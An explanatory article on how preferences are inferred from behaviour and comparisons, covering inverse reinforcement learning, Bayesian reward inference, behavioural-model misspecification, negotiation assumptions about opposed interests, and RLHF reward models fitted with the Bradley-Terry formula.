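# Assumptions about human preferences in value learning, including assumed opposition of interests

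## How preferences are inferred from behaviour

Preference inference is the task of working out what someone wants from what they do. The observer may be another person or a piece of software. Economists and psychologists know the idea as revealed preference. Machine learning researchers study a version called inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a numerical description of the goal from a record of behaviour over many steps. Negotiation software also infers preferences. A program that bargains over a contract has to guess from the other side's offers which terms that side cares about.

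To infer a person's preferences from their behaviour, an observer has to make assumptions about how well the person's actions track their wishes, what sort of wishes a person can have and, where two parties deal with each other, how their interests relate. A chess player can safely assume that the opponent wants the exact opposite result, because the rules make one player's win the other's loss. A buyer who assumes the same of a seller may be wrong, and may miss a deal that both would have liked.

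AI developers face the problem of inferring preferences when they choose a training objective. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the examples of a robot arm that should grasp objects safely and a language model that should always speak politely. Writing a scoring rule by hand for either task is extremely difficult, because a system can usually find an unintended way to score well. Developers can instead learn the rule from data about people, but then any error in the inference becomes part of what the system learns to pursue.

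AI agents have also begun to bargain on people's behalf. For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models interview 69 employees about what they would buy and sell, and at what prices. One agent per person then haggled over real belongings in an office marketplace. The interviews took less than ten minutes and the agents closed deals without asking for approval, so they had to infer any preferences the interviews hadn't covered. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reported that before sending its own agents into such negotiations, Anthropic was consulting law firms on how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other party. That is hard to do without some idea of what the other party needs.

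### Utilities, rewards and policies

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the party prefers. It suits choices with a definite result, such as which job to take or which contract to sign. For behaviour that consists of hundreds of small decisions, such as driving to work, researchers use a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. These numbers are added up over time, usually with less weight on later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1.

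A policy describes how someone acts in every situation. It can include chance, such as turning left at a certain junction on 70% of days and right on the others. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from a policy. In the version of the problem described in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), an observer sees a policy that came from an unknown reward function in some environment, and must find a reward function as similar as possible to the true one. The observer generally has to know which situations and actions exist, but may or may not know the discount factor or the probability that an action leads from one situation to another.

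*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) argues for inferring a reward function instead of copying behaviour directly, because a reward function is compact and carries over to new circumstances. If a bridge closes, a copied route to work is useless, but someone who knows that the driver wants to arrive early and dislikes motorways can plan a new one. Copying is simpler, though, and sometimes it is enough.

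How accurate the inferred reward has to be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward used for imitation need not match the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as it helps with the imitation. When the aim is to learn what a person wants, the reward does have to match their intentions, which is a harder standard to meet.

To infer preferences from behaviour, an observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed link from preferences to behaviour. The simplest model assumes that people always take the best available action. A common, less strict model is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones. The real link is far more complicated. According to Skalse and Abate, a complete account of it would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Some misspecification, a mismatch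 between the assumed model and how people really behave or what they really want, is therefore almost unavoidable, and the practical question is how much damage a given mismatch does.

### Bayes' rule for preferences

Even with a behavioural model, one pattern of behaviour usually fits several aims. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with a world of four situations. In one of them, the agent's preferred action leads back to the same situation with probability 0.4, and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The agent's policy keeps bringing it back to this situation, which may be rewarding in itself or may only be a way to reach one of the other two that the agent values. Because the behaviour fits both explanations, Ramachandran and Amir have the observer spread probability over many reward functions instead of settling on one.

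Bayes' rule describes how to do the spreading. Write R for a candidate reward function (or utility function) and D for the observed behaviour. Then

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

The term P(R) is the prior, the probability that the observer assigns to R before seeing any behaviour. P(D | R) is the likelihood, which comes from the behavioural model and is the probability of this behaviour if R were what the person really wanted. P(D) is the overall probability of the behaviour, averaged over all the candidates, and dividing by it only ensures that the results add up to one. The left-hand side is the posterior, the observer's revised belief in R.

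What an observer infers from a choice depends on their prior and on how reliably they assume people choose what they prefer. For example, an observer sees a colleague take tea in the canteen and considers only two candidates, "prefers tea" and "prefers coffee", with a prior of 0.5 each. If the observer assumes that people take the drink they prefer nine times out of ten, the posterior for tea is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If the observer assumes that they do so only six times out of ten, perhaps because the queues differ, the posterior is 0.6. With the nine-in-ten assumption and a prior of 0.2 for tea, it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

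More data helps some observers more than others. After three cups of tea in a row, the doubtful observer has reached 0.99, and the low prior hardly matters. The observer with the six-in-ten model, who started from even odds, is still at 0.77. If an observer gives a candidate a prior of exactly zero, no amount of behaviour can raise that probability, because multiplying by zero gives zero.

The three-cup calculation multiplies the probabilities of the separate choices, which is valid only under further assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the observed agent is trying to maximise its total reward, and so is not exploring, and that its policy does not change over time. A new employee who is still trying the different drinks on the menu would violate both assumptions.

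Later work has kept the rule and varied what goes into it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the framework as compatible with different models of the observed person, each of which produces a different likelihood. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formula and notes that the probabilities of how the world responds to an action cancel, because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator. This leaves the probability of the person's choices, regardless of how the world happened to respond.

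With more than a handful of candidate reward functions, the posterior is usually too complicated to calculate exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the possible reward functions and spends more time at the probable ones. An observer acting on the person's behalf can then average the sampled reward functions and follow the policy that is best for the average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this choice minimises the expected loss under the posterior, so how well it serves the person depends on how accurate the prior and the likelihood are.

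### Three kinds of assumption

All the assumptions about how behaviour follows from preferences enter through the likelihood, and they cover more than how often people make mistakes. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) survey methods by which one agent predicts another. They compare the methods by whether each treats the other agent's choices as fixed by the circumstances or partly random, lets the agent's behaviour change over time, and assumes in advance which factors the agent considers. Albrecht and Stone note that a model without randomness is easier to learn but cannot represent errors or deliberate unpredictability. The assumption of unchanging behaviour is especially doubtful in bargaining, since each side responds to the other's latest offer.

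Before seeing any behaviour, the observer makes assumptions about the form of a person's preferences. These assumptions determine which candidate preferences the observer considers and which start out as plausible. Ramachandran and Amir assume that reward depends only on the situation, not on the action, partly to avoid reading too much into limited data. They suggest a prior concentrated around zero for tasks where most situations probably matter little. For tasks with a goal to reach, they prefer a prior under which most situations have low rewards and a few have high ones.

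Researchers who model negotiation usually assume an additive utility, which is a weighted sum of separate scores, one for each issue. Issues are the matters to be settled, such as the cost, size and colour of a car in Albrecht and Stone's example. Additivity keeps the number of unknowns small but ignores how one thing changes the value of another. In Anthropic's marketplace, an agent bought one employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very accurately, but a second snowboard is normally worth much less to someone who already has one, and a sum of separate scores for each item cannot represent this.

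When the observer has a stake in the outcome, the relation between the two parties' preferences also matters. A negotiator knows their own utility function and may treat it as a clue to that of their counterpart, the other party in a negotiation or game. In Bayes' rule, a belief about how the two utility functions relate belongs in the prior. This belief can be a slight lean towards expecting conflict or agreement. The opposite model is the extreme case, because it sets the counterpart's utility to one minus the negotiator's own and so gives every other candidate a prior of zero.

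Chess shows that assumptions about behaviour are separate from assumptions about opposed interests. According to Albrecht and Stone, the classic approach to programming such games was to choose each move against a flawless, worst-case adversary. Researchers later dropped the assumption of flawless play, because real players have limitations that a program can exploit, but they had no reason to drop the assumption of opposed interests, which the rules guarantee. Albrecht and Stone write that the term "opponent modelling" took hold because so much of the early work concerned competitive games. The term has since spread to settings where interests may not be opposed, and it is still the title of a chapter in de Jonge's textbook *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025). "Counterpart" is the safer word because it doesn't assume what the other side wants.

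### A negotiation over two issues

Suppose that you and a counterpart have two issues to settle, A and B, and can divide each of them in any proportion. Both of you want as much as possible of both. You care mostly about A, with weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. The counterpart's weights are the reverse, 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B. If a is your share of A and b is your share of B, each between 0 and 1, the two additive utilities are

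your utility = 0.8a + 0.2b

counterpart's utility = 0.2(1 − a) + 0.8(1 − b)

Either side gets 0 from receiving nothing and 1 from receiving everything. Three deals show how much depends on who gets what:

| Deal | Your utility | Counterpart's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take all of A, the counterpart takes all of B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Each takes half of A and half of B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
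| You take all of B, the counterpart takes all of A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The even split fails this test because the trade in the top row gives both sides 0.8 instead of 0.5. The top row passes. If you also asked for a quarter of B, you would get 0.85, but the counterpart would drop to 0.6. That deal is also efficient, as is the one in which you take everything and the counterpart gets nothing, so an efficient deal need not be fair.

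Two parties have exactly opposed, or zero-sum, utilities when the utilities sum to a constant, so that one side's gain is always the other's equal loss. The sums in the table range from 0.4 to 1.6, so you and this counterpart are not exactly opposed, even though you compete on each individual issue, since more of A for you always means less of A for them. A good trade is possible because you and they weight the issues differently.

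If the counterpart had the same weights as you, 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, their utility would be 0.8(1 − a) + 0.2(1 − b), which is exactly one minus yours. The deals in the table would give them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and give you 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Because your utilities would sum to 1 under every possible division, no trade could help both of you, and every division would be Pareto-efficient. So in a negotiation like this one, assuming that the counterpart's interests are the exact opposite of yours means assuming that they have the same priorities as you.

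However, the sums depend on how each party's utility is scaled. Doubling all of the counterpart's utilities would not change their preferences, but the total would no longer be constant in the zero-sum case. The test for exact opposition therefore requires both utilities to be on a common scale, here from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Pareto efficiency does not require a common scale, because it compares each party's utility only with that party's own utility under another deal.

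## Assumptions about rationality when learning from a person's actions

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the field from there and compares it with an older branch of economics that has the same aim.

Most methods start with a guess at the reward function, often a weighted sum of features such as minutes of driving, tolls and motorway miles. They then use the behavioural model to predict how a person with that reward function would behave, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They compare the prediction with the recorded behaviour, adjust the weights to bring the two closer, and predict again.

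Ng and Russell assumed that the person always acts optimally. Even a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour under this assumption, because no action is better or worse than another. Many reward functions fit, so they looked for one that made the demonstrated behaviour better than every alternative by a margin. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes mistaken, and that the listed features always leave out something the person cared about. Assuming strict optimality works badly for such demonstrations. If a driver takes the motorway on nine days and the back road on the tenth, with nothing else changed, both choices can be optimal only if the driver finds the two routes exactly equally good.

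Later methods therefore assume that people choose with some randomness. The largest published application of these methods that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 project on Google Maps, which fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### Three behavioural models

Three behavioural models dominate the field: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person takes action a in situation s is

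P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the value of the action, meaning the total discounted reward that the person can expect from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow values. With β near zero the person picks almost at random, and with a very large β they nearly always pick the best action.

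In a single choice between two options, the value of each option is just its reward. Dividing the formula for option 1 by the formula for option 2 gives

P(1) / P(2) = exp(β(r₁ − r₂)), and so r₁ − r₂ = ln(P(1) / P(2)) / β

Suppose a person picks option 1 nine times in ten, so the odds are 9 to 1. The inferred reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, if β = 1, and about 1.1 if β = 2. An observer cannot tell from the choices which figure is right, because doubling β and halving all the rewards leaves every probability unchanged. With any positive β, these choices still imply that the person prefers option 1.

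The same holds for behaviour over many steps. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if a demonstrator is more or less random than the learner assumes, they behave just like one with the assumed randomness and a rescaled reward. Rescaling does no harm when the observer serves one person, but it can mislead an observer who compares people. If a second person picks option 1 only six times in ten, the same β gives a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.4, so this person seems to care about a fifth as much as the first, though they may just have been paying less attention.

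Somebody who picked option 1 every time would reveal less about the strength of their preference, since a gap of 5 and a gap of 500 would both fit those choices. An observer who uses this model learns how much people care from how often they choose the worse option.

Causal entropy maximisation assumes that the person maximises total reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, equal to α times the entropy of their choice at each step. Entropy measures how evenly the choice is spread over the available actions. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough model of people who allow for their own mistakes, though it sounds odd as a description of anybody's motives. They imagine a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if every connection works. An optimal planner might take the faster route, but a fallible traveller may prefer the direct train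 because it is harder to get wrong.

In a single choice, the causal entropy formula is the same as the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α. Over several steps, the two formulas can favour different options. For example, a commuter can walk to stop A, where one bus leaves and is worth 1.2 to her, or to stop B, where two buses leave and are worth 1 each. With no discounting and both α and β set to 1, a Boltzmann-rational commuter goes to stop A 55% of the time. For a causal entropy maximiser, the choice between two equal buses adds ln 2 to the value of stop B, which brings it to about 1.69, so she goes there 62% of the time. An observer who saw the 62% and assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that each bus at B was worth about 0.5 more to her than the bus at A, when it is worth 0.2 less.

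Economists derived the same formulas from a different assumption. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affected them. The difference matters when an assistant sees a choice that looks like a mistake, because it should correct the choice if it was a slip but leave it alone if the person had a reason the observer couldn't see.

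### Which errors each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how far real behaviour can depart from each model before the inference fails. They imagine an observer with unlimited data who finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy if the assumed model were true. They compare this reward function with the true one by two standards: the weaker requires both to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires both to rank all policies in the same order.

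| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking is usually out of reach even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any kind of noise, if the best action in each situation is always the most frequent | A wrong β only |
| Causal entropy maximisation | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α only |

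The top row holds because optimal behaviour reveals little about a person's reward function. Two reward functions can have the same best action and differ on everything else, so an observer can't tell which one belongs to a person who always takes the best action. The Boltzmann model does much better by the weaker standard, because the pattern of mistakes it assumes doesn't have to be exactly right. A person might make more mistakes when tired or avoid the worst ones altogether, and the observer would still learn what is best for them. This requires the person to take the best action more often than any other single action, which they may not do when habit or temptation is strong.

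None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions change the world. This matters in practice because estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and programmers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct rate would give nearly correct results, and left the question for later work.

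In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1. They proved that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the learned reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, which they describe as a very large error. The same holds if the assumed model of the environment is wrong. Both results apply to all three standard models of behavior, in any environment where actions make a difference.

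For example, suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and adds two terms to the reward function: plus 900 for entering a certain room, and minus 1,000 for the next step, whatever it is. Discounted by one step, the minus 1,000 counts as minus 900, so the terms cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same. The observer can't tell from any amount of data whether the terms belong there. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.91, the second term counts as minus 910, and the two terms add up to minus 10 for every visit to the room, which is enough to outweigh true rewards of around 1.

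Errors about the world have a similar effect. If an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 10 have the same average as rewards of 1,010 and −990. If the first outcome's true probability is 0.51, the average of the second pair rises to 30.

These results concern what an observer can guarantee, and a sensible program would rarely infer a reward function with numbers like 1,010 and minus 990. Ramachandran and Amir's prior, which concentrates around zero, would make such a function very improbable. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates may avoid some of the bad cases, but point out that the observer must then be sure that the true reward function is among those that remain. The observer would be replacing an assumption about the person's behaviour with one about the form of their preferences.

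The results also weaken the usual argument for inferring rewards instead of copying behaviour, which is that a reward function still works when circumstances change. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function learned in one environment may have the wrong optimal policies in another, even when the behavioural model is exactly right. For example, an observer who knows a driver's route to work may not know what the driver would want after a bridge closes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, has a more encouraging result for a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal, so that a reward function near the true one explains their behaviour. The learned reward function then carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error.

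### How much damage a small error does

The theorems about discounting concern one specific mistake. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked more broadly whether the inferred reward is nearly right when the assumed model of the person is nearly right in every situation. They studied a learner that picks the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable.

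Their first theorem applies when actions can vary continuously. For any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The recorded actions are even the ones this person was most likely to take.

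In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter, also between 0 and 1, determines whether low or high numbers earn more. If an observer sees a single pick close to 1, they would naturally infer that the parameter is also close to 1. But the person could have a parameter below 0.001 and a peculiar tendency to favour a tiny interval around the number they picked. The interval is so narrow that the tendency barely changes their behaviour overall, but it would make the observer's inference from this pick badly wrong.

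Hong and colleagues regard this case as contrived, since the person's quirk has to sit exactly where the data happen to fall. Their second theorem excludes such quirks with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires behaviour to respond smoothly and consistently to reward. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never turn them towards vanilla. When both the real person and the assumed model meet the condition,

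expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The average covers the situations that the person actually visits, and the model's error is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c reflects how strongly behaviour depends on reward. If behaviour hardly depends on reward, c is small and the limit is too high to be useful.

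For a wrong discount rate, Hong and colleagues bound the error in the model by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference between the discount factors) / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is about 7. With factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it is 400. The limit falls in proportion to the mistake, but for a person who looks far ahead it is so high that it gives little information about the actual error.

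The experiments were more reassuring than the formula, because small errors in the learner's model of the person produced small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues used three small grid worlds in which a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or travel past lava to a goal worth more, and the learner had to infer how much more. They made the simulated person short-sighted, or overconfident about where each move would lead. They found the same result in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, with simulated players who misjudged the physics or were still learning.

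The researchers also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed they played near-optimally inferred the wrong location for the landing pad, and its estimate improved as the researchers made its model of the players more accurate. The test was an easy one, though, because the researchers combined the ten people's play into a single imitated policy and the learner had to infer only one number.

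Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate answer different questions about a slightly wrong discount rate, which is why they seem to disagree. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which rules out the cancelling terms in the example of the room. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also criticise the measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically far apart and rank every policy identically, or be close together and rank them in opposite orders. They call strong log-concavity an opaque condition, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

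The criticism is fair, but the scale that Skalse and Abate prefer ignores the size of rewards, so it treats a person who picks option 1 in 51% of cases as the complete opposite of a person who picks it in 49%. On this scale, a small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the reward under any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model. Mistaking one person for the other does little harm if both are nearly indifferent, but more if they care a great deal and choose badly.

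Better models of people are therefore useful, especially when the observer has many candidate reward functions to choose from. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases. They compared a learner that knew the type of bias with one that always made the standard assumption of Boltzmann rationality. The harm from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between one bias and another.

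### What a person can do, knows and is tempted by

A program can have a good model of how people choose and still be wrong about the situation they are choosing in. Steinhardt and Evans listed the ways this can happen in an essay later republished on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

An observer can be wrong about what the person is able to do. If a program wrongly assumes that an action was available, it may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. Deciding what counts as an action is also hard. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on mental processes that the video doesn't show. A program that labels the blow as an ordinary action therefore assumes, without evidence, that it reveals the pilot's values.

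Mistakes about what a person knows may be more common. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes full knowledge has to find another reason for the trip, and may conclude that the person wanted a walk. It may also conclude that someone who keeps forgetting passwords enjoys resetting them. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

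The person can also know more than the observer. For example, a doctor may respond to how a patient looks even if nobody recorded it. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such gaps in medical data can make near-optimal decisions look like mistakes and so distort the inferred rewards. They search for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal. If a small and plausible change is enough, the expert may have seen something that wasn't recorded.

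Temptation causes another kind of error. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a program that observes Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Writing it lowers her utility by 1 unit whenever she does it, and waiting brings her no benefit, so a fully rational person would write it on the first day or not at all. Alice cares about the paper but puts it off until the last day. The program assumed that she chose optimally, with some noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less than 1 unit to her. When she finally wrote it, the program attributed all her behavior to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started.

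A second program allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, so the work always looks more bearable tomorrow. This program never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. Alice's behavior also shows how the Boltzmann model can fail the condition in the table, because on eight of the nine days she didn't do what was best for her.

Short-sightedness can mislead an observer even without procrastination. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a person in a grid world looks at most four steps ahead, so they head for the reward at the bottom without considering a larger one at the top. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward is not much smaller, since otherwise such a person would head for the top.

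Checking whether the inferred reward function predicts what the person does next is a weak way to catch such errors, as Steinhardt and Evans explain. Suppose somebody spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that infers they enjoy boring tasks will be right on 99 of the 100 days. A program that correctly infers the goal could be right on all 100, but a few small errors in its model of the plan would make it less accurate than the first.

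Much of the work since then has replaced one unrealistic assumption at a time. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier attempts to allow for human error still assumed that the person's policy stays fixed. The paper instead infers the reward function of someone who is still learning how to get what they want.

### Telling beliefs from preferences

The closed café is one example of a general problem. A person's actions depend on both what they want and what they think will happen, and an observer sees neither. Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey describes what an observer must already know to tell the two apart.

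Suppose a person faces 10 situations with 3 possible actions in each. A complete record of how often they take each action in each situation contains 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to one. By Rawat and Rust's count, the person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to contain 321 unknowns. Behaviour alone therefore cannot determine them all, however long the observer watches.

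An observer who knows what a person wants can work out what the person believes. Axel Anderson and colleagues did this with professional tennis players in 2025. They assumed that a server cares where the ball goes only because it affects the chance of winning the game. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer from the players' serve directions how the players thought each direction affected their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain the players' suboptimal serving. If they had assumed accurate beliefs instead, they would have had to explain the same serves by a wish for something other than winning.

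Researchers who want to infer preferences usually assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which the observer can estimate from data. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. Some recent methods skip the estimate and learn directly from recorded sequences of events, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still rely on rational expectations, only less visibly.

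Even when beliefs are accurate and the discount factor is known, the observer also needs to know either the form of the reward function, with few enough unknowns, or the reward of one action in every situation, as an anchor for the rest. In a 2026 study of people who read serial fiction in instalments, Peter Lee and colleagues used the option to stop reading as the anchor and set its reward to zero. This seems reasonable for a reader who can close the app, but it would be harder to defend for an employee thinking of quitting a job, which has drawbacks and attractions of its own.

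The data may not reveal that an anchor is wrong. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the observer sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. This always fits the observed behaviour perfectly. For the person who picks option 1 nine times in ten, it even gives the right answer under β = 1, since ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9. But when a decision involves several steps, this method mixes the reward of an action with the value of what the action leads to. The observer would infer that a commuter who buys a train ticket every morning enjoys buying tickets, and would expect her to keep buying them after the line had closed.

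Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that watching the same person in two environments determines their rewards up to a constant, provided the environments respond differently enough to the same actions. The proof assumes that the observer has the right model of the person's behaviour. An observer who makes no assumptions about the person's rationality cannot rule out that the person wants the opposite of what they choose. Some researchers therefore try to learn people's biases from data, or keep every reward function that fits instead of picking one. Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on people of limited rationality, or on how to tell whether a poor choice comes from a mistaken belief or from an inability to find the best option.

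## Assumptions when learning from a person's comparisons

A developer can also show people two results and ask which is better. People often find this far easier than giving a calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). AI companies use such judgements to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Judges compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores each answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but makes the same assumptions about the judges.

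### Fitting a reward model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two options, with β set to 1. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point more wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points more wins 95%.

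To fit the reward model, a program works out the probability that the formula gives to each choice the judges actually made. It then adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible, by minimising

loss = −Σ ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If judges pick A over B in 75% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when A's score is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than B's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. In practice, a neural network calculates the scores from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has judged.

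The formula assumes that all judges share one utility function, so any disagreement between them counts as error. It also assumes that how often judges err depends only on the gap between the answers' scores. Finally, it assumes that judges see everything that affects how good an answer is.

Consistency under the formula means that the odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by 6 to 1. Real judgements can violate this badly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because different features decide different comparisons. If each answer in such a cycle wins 70% of the time against the next, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no scores fit exactly, training finds those whose predictions come closest to the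 observed choice rates. Pairs that judges compared more often count for more.

A perfect fit does not prove that the scores measure anyone's utility. Suppose a developer uses no judges and instead labels all of a strong model's answers "preferred" and all of a weak model's answers "rejected". Pukdee and colleagues show that the formula fits exactly if the two models write independently. The score then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given answer, whether or not anyone would like it.

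### Judges who want different things

Suppose that 60% of judges prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer answer B by 10 units, and every judge always picks the answer they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the fitted model scores A about 0.4 (ln 1.5) higher than B. But if a unit of utility counts the same for everyone, B is better on average by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units.

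The same choices could have come from very different groups of judges:

| The 60% prefer A by | The 40% prefer B by | Fitted model favours | Average utility favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | A by 0.4 | B by 3.4 |
| 1 | 1 | A by 0.4 | A by 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | A by 0.4 | A by 5.6 |

Recruiting more judges doesn't help, because every group in the table produces the same 60% however large it is.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the judgements but is not an input to the reward model. In the example, the hidden context is the judge's identity, but it could also be the instructions a judge received or the day of the week. The paper proves that if judges compare all pairs equally often, the fitted model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average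 share of the votes against each of the others. The paper's own example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

Under Borda count, the order of two answers can depend on a third. Suppose the 60% rank three answers A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, which averages 70%, so the fitted model now puts B first. It would do so even if the 60% cared so much more than the 40% that A was better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that judges who understand the rule have a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to win can pretend to like B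 even less than C.

Whether vote-counting is a fault depends partly on what the developer wants. It ignores how strongly people feel, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, whom Siththaranjan and colleagues warn it could be dangerous to cater to. A developer who wants the highest average utility has a harder problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank options correctly by average utility from comparisons of this kind.

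Judges who make mistakes reveal slightly more about the strength of their preferences. If the judges in the first example followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the 60% who prefer A would pick it only 73% of the time, and the other 40% would almost never pick it. A would win 44% of comparisons, and the fitted model would correctly favour B, though by 0.25 instead of the actual average of 3.4. But if the 60% preferred A by 3 units, A would win 57% of comparisons and the model would favour A again, even though B would still be better by 2.2 on average.

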